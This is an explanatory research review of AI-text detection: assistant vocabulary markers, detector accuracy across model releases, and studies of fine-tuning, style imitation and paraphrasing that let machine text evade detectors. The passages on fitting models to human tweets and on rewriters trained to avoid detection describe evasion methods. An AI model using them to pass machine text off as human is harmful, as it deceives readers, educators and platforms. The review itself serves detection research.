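Assistants also overuse some of the same words. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared human and machine continuations of the same texts. In a sample of 100,000 English continuations, "emphasize" occurred 16 times in the human text and 5,180 times in the machine text. Words for care, emphasis and importance were among the most overused in several languages.

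This sameness helps a detector trained on one assistant recognize text from others. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) trained classifiers on tweets by one assistant and tested them on tweets by others. A classifier trained on GPT-4o was 99.5% accurate on GPT-4o-mini and 94.4% accurate on Meta's Llama-3-8B. One trained on Llama-3-8B was 97.8% accurate on GPT-4o. Accuracy was sometimes lower, such as 71.3% for a classifier trained on GPT-4o-mini and tested on the smallest Llama model. Assistants also have individual habits, which is why the strongest models of 2026 can identify the lab behind a text.

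### Fitting a model to human examples

Developers can replace the assistant style with further training on ordinary human writing. Dawkins and colleagues did this with four assistants, using up to 2,000 tweets on random topics from 2019. Training cost between 3 cents and $26 per model. They then asked the original and the fitted versions for tweets that took a given stance on a controversial topic, such as Brexit or abortion, and mixed the results with an equal number of human tweets. The table shows how often different judges correctly identified the source of tweets in the tests of GPT-4o:

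| Judge | Original GPT-4o | GPT-4o fitted to 2,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on that version's own tweets | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Human judges | 61.2% | 53.9% |

GPTZero did no better than guessing at detecting tweets from the fitted GPT-4o, and the 250 human participants did only slightly better (guessing would be right about 50% of the time). The original GPT-4o wrote longer tweets than people and used far more emojis and contractions. These differences almost disappeared after fitting, although the fitted model used fewer hashtags than people.

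A classifier trained on the original GPT-4o's tweets was right only 50.5% of the time about the version fitted to tweets. Everything useful it had learned was about the assistant style. Dawkins and colleagues conclude that a detector needs examples from the exact model it faces, and someone running an influence campaign would keep that model private. Their own figures for GPT-4o are a little more hopeful. A classifier trained on a sister version, which they had fitted to 800 tweets, was 69.4% accurate. But the sister version had learned from the same collection of tweets, and an outsider wouldn't usually have such a version.

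The fitted model's tweets still differed from human ones, since the best classifier did much better than chance. A single tweet is also very little text, and accuracy rises when a classifier can judge several. If it is right 71.6% of the time on both human and machine tweets, a majority vote over 25 independent tweets would be right about 99% of the time. Fitting therefore protects a single post from detection much better than it protects an account that posts every day, if the investigator has a suitable classifier.

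### Asking an assistant to imitate an author

Most users never train a model, but anyone can ask an assistant to imitate a writer. Epoch AI tested this in 2026 using five passages of about 500 words from each of 99 established authors (33 bloggers, 33 fiction writers and 33 scientists). All the passages dated from before 2022. For each author, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read the five passages and wrote a new piece in the same style, on a subject the model chose. Epoch AI then gave each model a plain request for a piece on the same subject, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". This produced 297 imitations and 297 plainly prompted pieces to compare with the 495 human passages.

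| Error | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Plainly prompted pieces missed | 0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Imitations missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Imitations missed in fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitations missed in blogs | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitations missed in scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |

The plainly prompted pieces are the clearest evidence about current assistants. Written by three leading 2026 models in their default style, they escaped detection less than 1% of the time. Even if these models' default writing is becoming more like human writing, it is still easy to distinguish from it.

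Giving a model five sample passages to imitate made its writing harder to detect, but the detectors still caught 82% to 90% of the imitations, so the samples evidently don't remove most of the assistant style. Fitting a model to tweets had a larger effect on GPTZero, though tweets are also much shorter than Epoch AI's passages.

Which model's imitations escaped detection most often depended on the detector. Pangram missed 20% of Gemini's imitations and 5% of those by each of the other two models, while Originality.ai missed GPT-5.5's most often, at 27%. The highest miss rate was Pangram's on Gemini's scientific pieces, at 16 of 33, but that rate is very uncertain because there were so few texts.

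Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict, meaning part human and part AI, as a miss. Counting these verdicts as detections would have lowered the miss rate on imitations to 6.1% for Pangram and 8.8% for GPTZero. The test used the June 2026 versions of the detectors, which predate Pangram 4.

Scientific writing may be the hardest kind to distinguish from human work because the assistant style is already close to it. Milička and colleagues compared the chat version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a version that simply continues text. The two versions' fiction differed greatly on two of the six dimensions, while their news and academic prose was about the same. The dense, impersonal prose that a chat model tends to write stands out less in a physics paper than in a short story. Scientists also follow tighter conventions than novelists, which leaves fewer choices that could distinguish a model's writing from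 theirs.

### Whether people are starting to write like machines

The gap between human and machine writing could also shrink because people start to use language more like models do. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews studies of words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous". The use of these words in about 740,000 hours of podcasts and in 360,000 academic talks rose abruptly after ChatGPT's release. Researchers attributed the rise to ChatGPT after comparing it with an estimate of what would have happened without the model.

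In writing, the same words, such as "delve", are poor evidence that people's own language has changed, because an author may have picked up the word or pasted in a sentence from a language model. The review cites one estimate that at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024 were processed with a language model, and another that models had modified 22% of the text in recent computer science papers. Speakers at academic conferences can also read from a script that a chatbot wrote.

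Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, avoided this problem by studying unscripted conversation. They collected 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022. Of 34 words that earlier work had linked to AI, 20 occurred in the recordings. Use of those 20 rose by about 23% on average, while use of synonyms such as "explore" and "examine" rose by about 3%, which could be chance.

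"Surpass" and "boast" more than doubled in frequency, but both had been very rare. "Delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, too small a change to rule out chance. "Crucial" and "realm" became significantly less common.

Part of the average increase may have causes other than people copying chatbots. "Align" rose by 37%, perhaps because guests on technology podcasts now talk about aligning AI. Lex Fridman's show supplied about 21% of the earlier words and 31% of the later ones, so a change in the mix of speakers could also have shifted the result. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the change or the language was already moving that way.

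Even if AI caused all of the change in human usage, that change is far too small to close the gap. A few words became 23% more common on average, while machine continuations overuse "emphasize" by a factor of more than 300. In the podcasts, people used "emphasize" slightly less after 2022. Faster change in human writing would still cause problems for detectors, because developers estimate their false-positive rates mostly from older text.

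### Whether developers have reason to change the assistant style

For now, the assistant style comes with qualities that developers want, and no company would sell a raw base model as a writing tool just because its prose looks more human. Anand and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare continuations by assistants and base models. It picked the assistant's version as more fluent in 94% of comparisons and more relevant in 97%. A language model may be biased toward writing like its own, but one of the researchers also rated a smaller set blind and preferred the assistants' versions too.

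Much of the style may come from the people who rate models' answers. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites work that could not explain the overused words by model architecture, tokenization or training data, and a later study that traced them more directly to learning from human feedback. Anderson and colleagues cite a finding that people tend to prefer polished answers with less substance to rougher answers with more. As long as developers train on such preferences, more capable models won't necessarily write more like ordinary people.

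But a model can be useful without this style. The fitted GPT-4o still wrote tweets on request, without most of the habits that make an assistant's writing recognizable. Anand and colleagues call for post-training that keeps the benefits without narrowing the range of styles, and Milička and colleagues want developers to adopt their benchmark as a standard test.

Commercial pressure could have the same effect. People who put their name to a text have reason to want it to sound like them, so a company could fit its assistant to each customer's writing. Detectors that rely on the assistant style would then lose their main clue, even if the underlying models were no better at predicting human text. The company could still watermark the output.

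## What happens to detectors when a new model is released

A detector can miss a new model's text because the model writes differently from the ones the detector was trained on, even if the text is no closer to human writing. Between August 2025 and June 2026, OpenAI released a new version of its main model about every nine weeks, so a detector's measured accuracy can soon be out of date.

### One set of abstracts, 23 models

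Nakajima and Mizuno measured this problem on scientific abstracts. They had 23 model versions rewrite each of 4,000 abstracts from the journal PNAS, published between 2009 and 2018. The versions date from June 2023 to August 2026. Fourteen came from OpenAI, five from Alibaba's Qwen series and four from Meta.

They then trained many detectors of the same design, each a small language model that learned from human abstracts and machine rewrites. Every detector trained on the same papers and the same number of rewrites, and only the versions behind the rewrites differed. Each threshold was the score that 1% of a separate set of human abstracts exceeded. Detection rates depended heavily on the training data:

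- Detectors trained on the version they were judging caught a median of 99.9% of its rewrites.
- Adding all the company's earlier versions, with the total number of rewrites unchanged, lowered the median slightly, to 99.3%.
- Detectors trained only on a company's earlier versions usually did well, but failed badly on two new versions.
- Detectors trained only on a company's oldest version varied most. One trained on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 or any later OpenAI version, while one trained on Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of those by Qwen3.8, released almost two years later.

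Training a detector only on earlier versions matches the situation on the day a new model comes out. Twenty of the versions had predecessors to train on. For 18 of them, the detection rate was at least 85.5%, with a median of 95.4%. For the other two, GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the rates were 26.6% and 3.8%.

These two failures don't seem to depend on the choice of detector, threshold or prompt. A much simpler detector, which only compares word frequencies, caught 4.4% of GPT-5's rewrites and 1.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Allowing a 5% false-positive rate raised the main detectors' detection rates to only 57.9% and 14.0%. The failures also appeared on a smaller set of 500 abstracts with two plainer prompts, one asking for academic language and the other for more clarity.

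Major changes to how a model works didn't necessarily make detectors fail. Meta switched to a different architecture for Llama 4, but a detector trained on Meta's earlier models still caught 99.2% of Llama 4's rewrites.

### Why some releases cause trouble

The failures followed changes in vocabulary. For each version, Nakajima and Mizuno pooled all the rewrites and calculated how often each word occurred. They then compared every pair of versions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of word frequencies and M is their average, it is

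JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 for identical frequencies and 1 for two vocabularies with no words in common. Suppose two models had only two words to choose from. If one model used them in a 60–40 ratio and the other in 40–60, the divergence would be about 0.03. At 90–10 and 10–90, it would be about 0.53.

The larger the divergence between two versions, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other. The rank correlation was −0.85 over all 253 pairs, and −0.79 after adjusting for the time between releases. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors. The result doesn't prove that vocabulary causes the failures, since versions with different vocabularies probably differ in other ways too.

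Some of the differences between models are easy to see. Two readers noted recurring patterns in 40 rewrites each by GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick, and the researchers counted how often those patterns occurred. GPT-5 used more em dashes than the original in 13 of its 40 rewrites, while Llama never did. Llama used "we" less often than the original in 28 of its rewrites, compared with 7 for GPT-5. A detector that had learned to treat a lack of "we" as a sign of machine writing would find that sign in fewer of GPT-5's rewrites.

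Models from the same period often resemble each other more than they resemble older models from their own company. A detector trained on the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, from the same month. A detector trained on OpenAI's GPT-4 caught 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-5.4.

**New detectors can fail on old models, too.** Three detectors, each trained on a different version of GPT-5.6, caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Among 104 pairs of versions from the same company, the detector trained on the newer version missed more than half of the older one's rewrites in 41 cases. The detector trained on the older version missed more than half of the newer one's rewrites in 47. If an institution stores essays and tests them again years later, a newer detector will help only if its developers kept the older models' output in its training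 data.

### Covering every model at once

One way to cover all 23 versions is to run 23 specialized detectors and flag an abstract if any of them does. Nakajima and Mizuno found that this caught at least 98.6% of each version's rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. False positives add up across detectors, as they do across watermark tests. If the detectors' errors were independent, they would flag 21% of the human abstracts, but the total is lower because they flag some of the same ones.

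A single detector trained on rewrites from all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of the human abstracts. It did well on most versions but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, although its training data included rewrites from that model.

The two approaches differ less than those figures suggest, because their false-positive rates are so far apart. The researchers also ran the 23 detectors with stricter thresholds, chosen so that together they would flag about 1% of human abstracts:

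| Screen | Human abstracts flagged | Median detection rate | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, each with a 1% threshold | 11.9% | about 100% | 1.4% |
| 23 detectors, stricter joint threshold | 1.1% | 99.3% | 16.4% |
| One detector trained on all versions | 0.8% | 97.2% | 33.8% |

At similar false-positive rates, the specialized detectors do better, although someone has to maintain 23 of them.

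The single detector may have done poorly on Muse-Glimmer partly because it trained on so little Muse-Glimmer text. It trained on 3,164 rewrites, about 138 per version. But training on every available rewrite still left an average miss rate of 37.9%, with a range of 10.7% to 74.7% over ten repetitions using different random splits of the papers. With the same training settings, 22 of 230 such detectors missed most of the text from the versions they had trained on. More data doesn't guarantee a successful update, so developers have to test the result.

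Training a detector on text from many companies' models also sometimes helps it catch text from a new model. A detector trained on the 22 versions before Muse-Glimmer caught 42.5% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, compared with 3.8% for one trained only on Meta's models. The wider range didn't help with GPT-5, where a detector trained on all 11 earlier versions caught 26.7% of the rewrites, almost exactly the same share as one trained only on OpenAI's models.

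### Pangram and GPT-5.4

A commercial detector trains on far more text than these experimental ones, but Pangram 3.3.2 still missed from 6.5% (GPT-5) to 79.8% (Muse-Glimmer) of Nakajima and Mizuno's rewrites. Newer model versions were not significantly harder for it to detect. GPT-5 had been very hard for detectors trained only on older models, but it was among the versions Pangram caught best, probably because Pangram's developers had had months to train on its text. Muse-Glimmer came out in August 2026, after the release of Pangram 3.3.2.

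The share of rewrites the detector missed also varied by subject, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. A conference or journal that screens submissions would therefore catch AI use more often in some fields than in others, even with a detector that almost never flags human work.

*Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) tested the detector Pangram just after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026. GPT-5.4 rewrote scientific abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, and Pangram classified only 34% of the rewrites as AI-written or AI-assisted, although it was nearly perfect on text by older models. In May Pangram released version 3.3.2, which did much better.

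Pangram reported that it detected 99.5% of GPT-5.4 text in the same period. Ren and colleagues can't explain the conflict, but they suggest that their texts may have differed in length from Pangram's, or that their prompt and subject may have been unfamiliar to the detector. If so, Pangram may have detected GPT-5.4's ordinary prose reliably all along and failed only on rewritten abstracts.

In Nakajima and Mizuno's tests, the experimental detectors trained on OpenAI's earlier versions still caught at least 85% of GPT-5.4's rewrites. A new release can make one detector fail and leave another almost unaffected, depending on what each was trained on.

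### Mathematical papers

A detector can also fail on an unfamiliar kind of writing. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) tested this on mathematics. They removed proofs and paragraphs of prose from papers posted on arXiv between 2019 and 2021, then gave a language model the rest of the paper and had it write the missing passage in the same style. They used fifteen models, including five they class as frontier models, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.

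Anyone who checks a published paper usually has only a PDF. Extracting the text from a PDF scrambles formulas, because it loses much of the layout that shows what is a fraction, an exponent or an index. The researchers therefore trained two detectors that can work from a PDF. One reads the extracted text, and the other, SnapJudge, looks at an image of the page. Both are adapted from Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion parameters. These are the shares of frontier-model passages that each detector caught:

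| Detector | Proofs | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4 on extracted text, with its own labels | 32% | 69% |
| Pangram 4 on extracted text, new threshold | 66% | 87% |
| New text detector | 88% | 92% |
| SnapJudge | 92% | 93% |

Every row except the top one uses a threshold with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The statistical detectors Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT each caught at most 0.6% of the frontier models' passages from extracted text.

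A new threshold alone doubled Pangram's detection rate on proofs. Pangram's scores still separated many machine-written proofs from human ones, but most of these machine-written proofs scored below its original threshold for calling a text AI. The exact gain is uncertain because Huang and colleagues set the new threshold using only 3,000 human passages, where a 0.1% false positive rate allows just three errors. Pangram's developers excluded mathematical prompts from their own evaluation, so their published error rates don't cover proofs.

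The recovery after training shows that machine-written proofs have a recognizable style. The detection rate was almost as high for proofs that another model judged correct as for those it judged incorrect, so the detectors weren't simply picking up mistakes. Deleting the formulas from the source files made detection much worse, which suggests that the style extends to how a model writes mathematics.

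Detectors trained on mathematical papers also worked well on some other kinds of writing. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, SnapJudge caught all the machine-written peer reviews in one public collection and 84% of the machine-written texts in RAID, a broad benchmark of text from older chat models. The only way to know whether a detector works on an unfamiliar subject is to test it.

To test the effect of a new model, Huang and colleagues trained a smaller version of SnapJudge repeatedly, leaving a different generator out of the training data each time. Its average detection rate on the omitted models was 81% for both proofs and prose, compared with 88% and 85% when it had trained on them. The rate for proofs fell further, by 11 points, with a detector that read the papers' source code. The researchers suspect that this detector relied on details such as which symbols a model types around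 a formula, which vary between models but don't appear on the printed page.

### Two new models in autumn 2026

The drop was much larger for two models that came out while the researchers were preparing their paper, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each wrote about 100 proofs and 100 paragraphs for the test. The researchers then added 1,150 passages by the two models to the training data, about 1.5% of the total, and trained the detectors again. The thresholds for SnapJudge correspond to a false-positive rate of 0.005%, close to the rate Pangram reports for its own labels:

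| Text | Pangram 4 | SnapJudge before | SnapJudge after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs by GPT-6 Astra | 11% | 20% | 75% |
| Proofs by Claude Opus 5.5 | 15% | 43% | 59% |
| Prose by GPT-6 Astra | 21% | 22% | 64% |
| Prose by Claude Opus 5.5 | 22% | 27% | 60% |

At the same strict threshold, SnapJudge caught 78% of proofs and 86% of prose by the five earlier frontier models, which were in its training data. Retraining brought it close to that level only on GPT-6 Astra's proofs. The text-based detectors improved less, and with so few passages, most of their gains on prose were too small to distinguish from chance. The detector that read the source code caught 41.5% of Opus 5.5's prose before retraining and 42% after.

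The remaining gap could mean that the new models' text is harder to distinguish from human writing, or that the detectors were trained on too little of it. GPT-6 Astra supplied 269 of the added passages, while each earlier frontier model had contributed more than 2,000 to the whole dataset.

These results are far below the detection rates of 97% or more that Pangram and the best general models have achieved on ordinary documents. But the task was unusually hard, because the passages were often short and full of formulas, and the prompt told the model to match a particular paper's style. The drop therefore reflects the unfamiliar kind of text and the style instruction, as well as the two new models.

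### Steady decline or sudden drops

If models were steadily approaching human writing, each generation should be a little harder to detect than the last, even for a detector trained on its output. If they only change their style from time to time, detection accuracy should drop suddenly at some releases and recover after retraining.

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoBench*, provide an early record. They ran 14 detection methods on text by 29 versions of seven model families, using news, stories, social media posts, medical answers and academic writing. Their own conclusion is that more advanced models are harder to detect, but the results for Fast-DetectGPT, one of the leading methods in the test, are less regular than that:

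| Model family | AUROC on successive versions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 to April 2024 | 0.78, 0.79, 0.78, 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet, February to October 2024 | 0.85, 0.86, 0.76 |
| Claude Haiku, March and October 2024 | 0.91, 0.65 |
| Qwen 1.5, 2 and 2.5 | 0.80, 0.82, 0.83 |

Detection stayed level for GPT-4 and improved slightly for Qwen, but fell for both Claude models with their October 2024 release. The score of RADAR, a trained detector, fell by only 0.02 on that version of Claude Haiku, so most of the drop was specific to the method.

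A detector can do worse on a new version of a model even if that version isn't more capable. Some of the versions Yu and colleagues tested were pruned, meaning that parts of the network had been removed to make it smaller and cheaper to run. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.95 on the chat version of Llama 2 and 0.61 on one of its pruned relatives with 1.3 billion parameters. The pruned model surely wasn't better at imitating people, but it probably chose less predictable words, which statistical detectors use as a sign of human writing.

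The best evidence against a steady decline comes from detectors trained on the same model version they were tested on. In Nakajima and Mizuno's main experiment, these detectors had a detection rate of at least 97.4% for every version from GPT-4 to Muse-Glimmer. At a 1% false-positive rate, that requires a total variation distance of at least about 0.96 between each version's rewrites and human abstracts. The two were still almost completely separate after three years of progress, but the features that distinguished them had changed, so older detectors relied on the wrong ones.

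Muse-Glimmer, the newest version, had the lowest rate and was also harder to learn from a small sample. With about 400 training papers instead of 3,164, a detector trained on Muse-Glimmer's rewrites caught 84.6% of them, while one trained on GPT-5's rewrites caught 99.0% of those. One model doesn't establish a trend, but if detectors needed more and more examples to learn each new model, that would be an early sign of convergence. Another would be if a detector's accuracy on GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 didn't recover after it had trained on several thousand of their passages.

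For now, the evidence fits sudden drops in detector performance followed by recovery better than a steady decline. But nearly all the recent evidence for these drops comes from scientific writing, and most of it from text that a model had rewritten or fitted into someone else's paper. In Epoch AI's test, commercial detectors missed less than 1% of the pieces written from plain prompts, even though one of the models, GPT-5.5, had come out only about two months before the detector versions tested.

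Desai and colleagues' test of Opus 5.5 on text by newer models suggests that general language models might also lose less accuracy than trained detectors when a new model is released. But that test used ordinary machine writing. Nakajima and Mizuno used harder material, as did Huang and colleagues, but neither study tested general models as detectors on it.

### How long a drop lasts

Only the GPT-5.4 episode has a clear beginning and end. It lasted between 8 and 12 weeks, from the model's release on March 5 until Pangram's update in May. The record covers only the start of the Muse-Glimmer episode. Pangram 3.3.2 was still missing four-fifths of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites in September. The company retired that version at the end of the month, and Nakajima and Mizuno didn't test its successor.

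In the abstracts experiment, only 2 of 20 releases caused a serious drop in detection, so a detector probably works on most new models immediately and fails on an occasional one for two or three months. If every release caused a serious drop, Pangram would be behind on OpenAI's newest model most of the time, because a repair takes 8 to 12 weeks and OpenAI releases a model roughly every nine weeks.

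That is still long enough to affect a whole admissions round or conference deadline, and people may not notice in time. Huang and colleagues used their source-code detector to track AI text on arXiv. The share of computer science prose that it flagged rose to 47.6% in May 2026 and fell to 40.8% in August. Researchers may have used AI less, or some may have switched to newer models that the detector misses. The flagged share in mathematics kept rising over the same months, but that doesn't show which explanation is correct.

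Instead of waiting for a published test, an institution can have a new model rewrite a few hundred documents of the kind the institution receives and run its detector on them. The vocabulary comparison that Nakajima and Mizuno propose might also warn of problems, and it needs only a sample of the new model's text. But it may not work for every detector. Nakajima and Mizuno's own detectors had little trouble with GPT-5.4, while Pangram missed most of GPT-5.4's abstracts.

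### What repair costs

The computing needed to update a detector is cheap. Huang and colleagues paid about 3 cents for each passage by a frontier model, because every request included an entire paper. At that price, the 1,150 passages by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 would have cost about $35, though newer models may be more expensive. Training SnapJudge took ten hours on four high-end graphics processors. The much smaller detectors that Ren and colleagues built took about 20 minutes on one. If a commercial detector stays behind for two months, the delay probably comes from the other work its developers have to do: noticing the problem, collecting text on many subjects, and checking that the update hasn't raised false positives or weakened detection of older models.

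Developers might avoid some retraining by including the first version of each model family in a detector's training data, as Yu and colleagues suggest. This raised one trained detector's AUROC by about 0.05 on later versions of GPT-4, but by less than 0.02 on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also helps little when a family changes sharply, as OpenAI's did with GPT-5.

Ren and colleagues propose a repair that needs no labeled text from the new model. It relies on the fact that texts by one model tend to resemble each other, even if nobody has seen that model before. In its simplest form it works like this:

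1. The developer collects texts that people are known to have written, along with a batch of new, unlabeled submissions.
2. A classifier learns to accept the known human texts while rejecting as much of the unlabeled batch as it can.
3. Human submissions in the batch resemble the known human texts, so the classifier can't reject them without rejecting those as well. It can reject the machine submissions.

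In tests on single sentences from arXiv abstracts, this method caught text by an unfamiliar model about as well as a detector trained on labeled examples. An ordinary detector trained on Llama 3.3 text caught only 55% of the sentences by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The method needs a batch that contains enough machine text, so it suits a conference with thousands of submissions better than a teacher with one suspicious essay. It also depends on the honest submissions resembling the known human texts.

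Changes in human writing weaken that assumption and make ordinary retraining less effective. Ren and colleagues simulated the problem by training a detector on human abstracts from 2010 and their machine-written counterparts. It wrongly flagged 14% of human sentences from 2010 and 27% of those from 2020, when hardly any scientists were using language models. Developers can generate new machine text for a few cents, but they can't easily get new human text that they know involved no AI. They may have to pay writers and find a way to ensure that those writers don't use AI. The best commercial detectors may not need new human text yet. Pangram 3.3.2's estimate of recent AI use on arXiv was close to that of a method designed to account for changes in human writing.

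## What paraphrasing and editing do to detection

When a detector fails on a new model's text, developers can usually fix it by training it on that text. That may not be enough if a second program rewrites the text before anyone checks it, because many of the words then come from the second program. Several companies sell such rewriting as "humanizing" and promise that detectors will classify the result as human work.

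### Paraphrasing in 2023

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) tested the detectors of the time with DIPPER, a paraphrasing model built for the purpose. Every detector was set to a 1% false-positive rate. On text by GPT-2, paraphrasing cut DetectGPT's detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%. Detection of an early watermark held up best, falling from 100% to 57.2%. Other detectors caught less even before paraphrasing. On text by GPT-3.5, the detection rate of OpenAI's classifier fell from 30% to 15.6%, and GPTZero's fell from 7.1% to 1.8%.

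In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan and colleagues paraphrased news passages up to five times in a row. At a 1% false-positive rate, watermark detection fell from 99.3% to 9.7%, and detection by a classifier trained on GPT-2 text fell from 100% to 60%. DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.252, so it usually scored a human passage as more machine-like than a paraphrased one.

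Repeated paraphrasing also damaged the text. Human raters gave 70% of passages a 4 or 5 out of 5 for keeping the original content after one round with DIPPER, and 61% after five. With Llama 2 as the paraphraser, the shares were 92% and 80%. The passages still read well, and at least 83% scored 4 or 5 for grammar and quality in every round. Sadasivan and colleagues call the damage slight. It may be slight for spam, but a student or journalist would care if one passage in five no longer kept its content well.

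### Searching a provider's stored outputs

Krishna and colleagues also proposed a defense in which the provider of a language model keeps a copy of every text the model writes. To check a document, the provider finds the most similar stored text and flags the document if the similarity exceeds a threshold. A paraphrase changes the wording but keeps most of the content, so the search can still find the original.

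A provider can check a text against its model's stored outputs. The limit that total variation distance sets on detectors doesn't apply to this check, because that limit holds only when the detector has nothing but the text. Even if the model wrote exactly like a person, its outputs would still match the stored copies.

When the database grew from 1 million to 15 million outputs, the share of paraphrased passages that the search caught fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for books and from 90.0% to 80.4% for encyclopedia entries, at a 1% false-positive rate. A popular chatbot would produce 15 million texts within days. If the encyclopedia rate kept falling ten points with every fifteenfold increase, it would be near 60% at three billion outputs, but this is only an extrapolation. The search also needs about 50 tokens of text to work well.

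A provider can afford to store its chatbot's outputs so that text can be checked against them. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's outputs would take up about five terabytes a month, roughly what a portable hard disk holds. Privacy is a bigger obstacle, since the provider would have to keep everyone's conversations and let others query them, even if each query returned only a yes or no. The method can't cover open models that people run on their own computers. It would also flag an essay that a student wrote alone and then asked the chatbot to proofread, because the database would hold the corrected version.

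Repeated paraphrasing reduced the search's accuracy from 100% to below 60% in Sadasivan and colleagues' tests. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* points out that it is unclear whether the search failed to recognize the same content in new words or the content had changed so much that the text was no longer a paraphrase. The falling ratings for content suggest that the content had changed that much in some of the misses.

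### When rewriting makes machine text easier to detect

Rewriting is guaranteed to make machine text harder to detect only if the human text goes through the same process.

Suppose that one program rewrites every text, whether a person or a machine wrote it. If h and m are the distributions of human and machine text before rewriting, and h′ and m′ are those after it, then

TV(h′, m′) ≤ TV(h, m)

If a detector did better on the rewritten texts, anyone could get the same result from the originals by rewriting them first and then running that detector. The originals must therefore be at least as easy to tell apart as the rewritten ones.

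The inequality doesn't apply if the program rewrites only the machine texts, because a detector then has to tell m′ from the untouched h. If the program puts the word "whilst" into 80% of its texts and people use it in 5% of theirs, the rewritten machine texts are at least 0.75 away from the human ones, however similar the two were before. If the program rewrote the human texts too, 80% of those would contain "whilst", and the word wouldn't help a detector.

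Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, measured both cases with DIPPER and nine detectors. These are their results for four of them:

| Detector | AUROC, no paraphrasing | AUROC, only machine text paraphrased | AUROC, both paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Lastde | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| RADAR | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

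Paraphrasing only the machine text raised the AUROC of five of the nine detectors. When DIPPER paraphrased both the human and machine text, no detector improved significantly. Shill and Nandi also tried paraphrasing every text before scoring it, hoping to expose machine text, but Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81. The inequality applies only to the best possible detector, but these ordinary detectors behaved in the same way.

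With a threshold that flags 1% of untouched human texts, all nine detectors caught fewer machine texts after paraphrasing, even where AUROC rose. Binoculars' detection rate fell from 74% to 68%. DIPPER made the machine texts' scores more alike, so fewer of them reached the threshold.

Other experiments show that rewriters leave traces of their own. When Baidya and colleagues had a small model lightly rewrite ChatGPT's answers, no detector's AUROC fell. A second, heavier round cut one classifier's detection rate from 99.5% to 67.5%. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2025) tests a detector that compares a text's style with 100 examples of the generator's normal writing. On Reddit comments, GPT-4o-mini's paraphrasing lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.59 but left the style detector at 0.99. A control that used the same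 examples but compared content instead of style scored only 0.75, so having the examples doesn't explain the result.

Rivera Soto and colleagues then trained their own rewriter to avoid detection and match a particular person's style. It evaded every detector they tried, including the style detector, when each had only one text to judge. With more texts, the detectors could tell human and machine writing apart again.

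### Opposite results for commercial rewriting tools

Jabarian and Imas ran all the machine passages in their 2025 audit through one commercial rewriting tool, and Pangram still caught at least 95% in every genre. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues used a different tool in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), and Pangram missed nearly all the rewritten machine text.

The study used 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013–2015 and half from 2023–2025. Gemini 3 Flash produced two rewrites of each abstract and one new abstract based on the article. Pangram missed less than 3% of the new abstracts before the commercial tool rewrote them.

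| | Jabarian and Imas | Karr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Reviews, blogs, news, résumés, novels | Scientific abstracts |
| Average length | About 80 to 1,000 words | About 180 words |
| Pangram version | May 2025 | 3.2 |
| Threshold | Tuned for each genre | 0.5 |
| Misses by Pangram after rewriting | 0% to 5% | 97% to 98.5% |
| Misses by GPTZero after rewriting | 26% to 77% | 96% |

Length doesn't explain the gap, because Pangram did well even on rewritten product reviews of about 80 words. Neither does the detector's age, since the newer version did worse. The tuned thresholds helped Pangram on short texts, where the threshold for a flag was below 0.01. But its average score on the recent abstracts after rewriting was only 0.03 to 0.04. The few texts it flagged could account for nearly all of that average, so a somewhat lower threshold would probably have caught few others.

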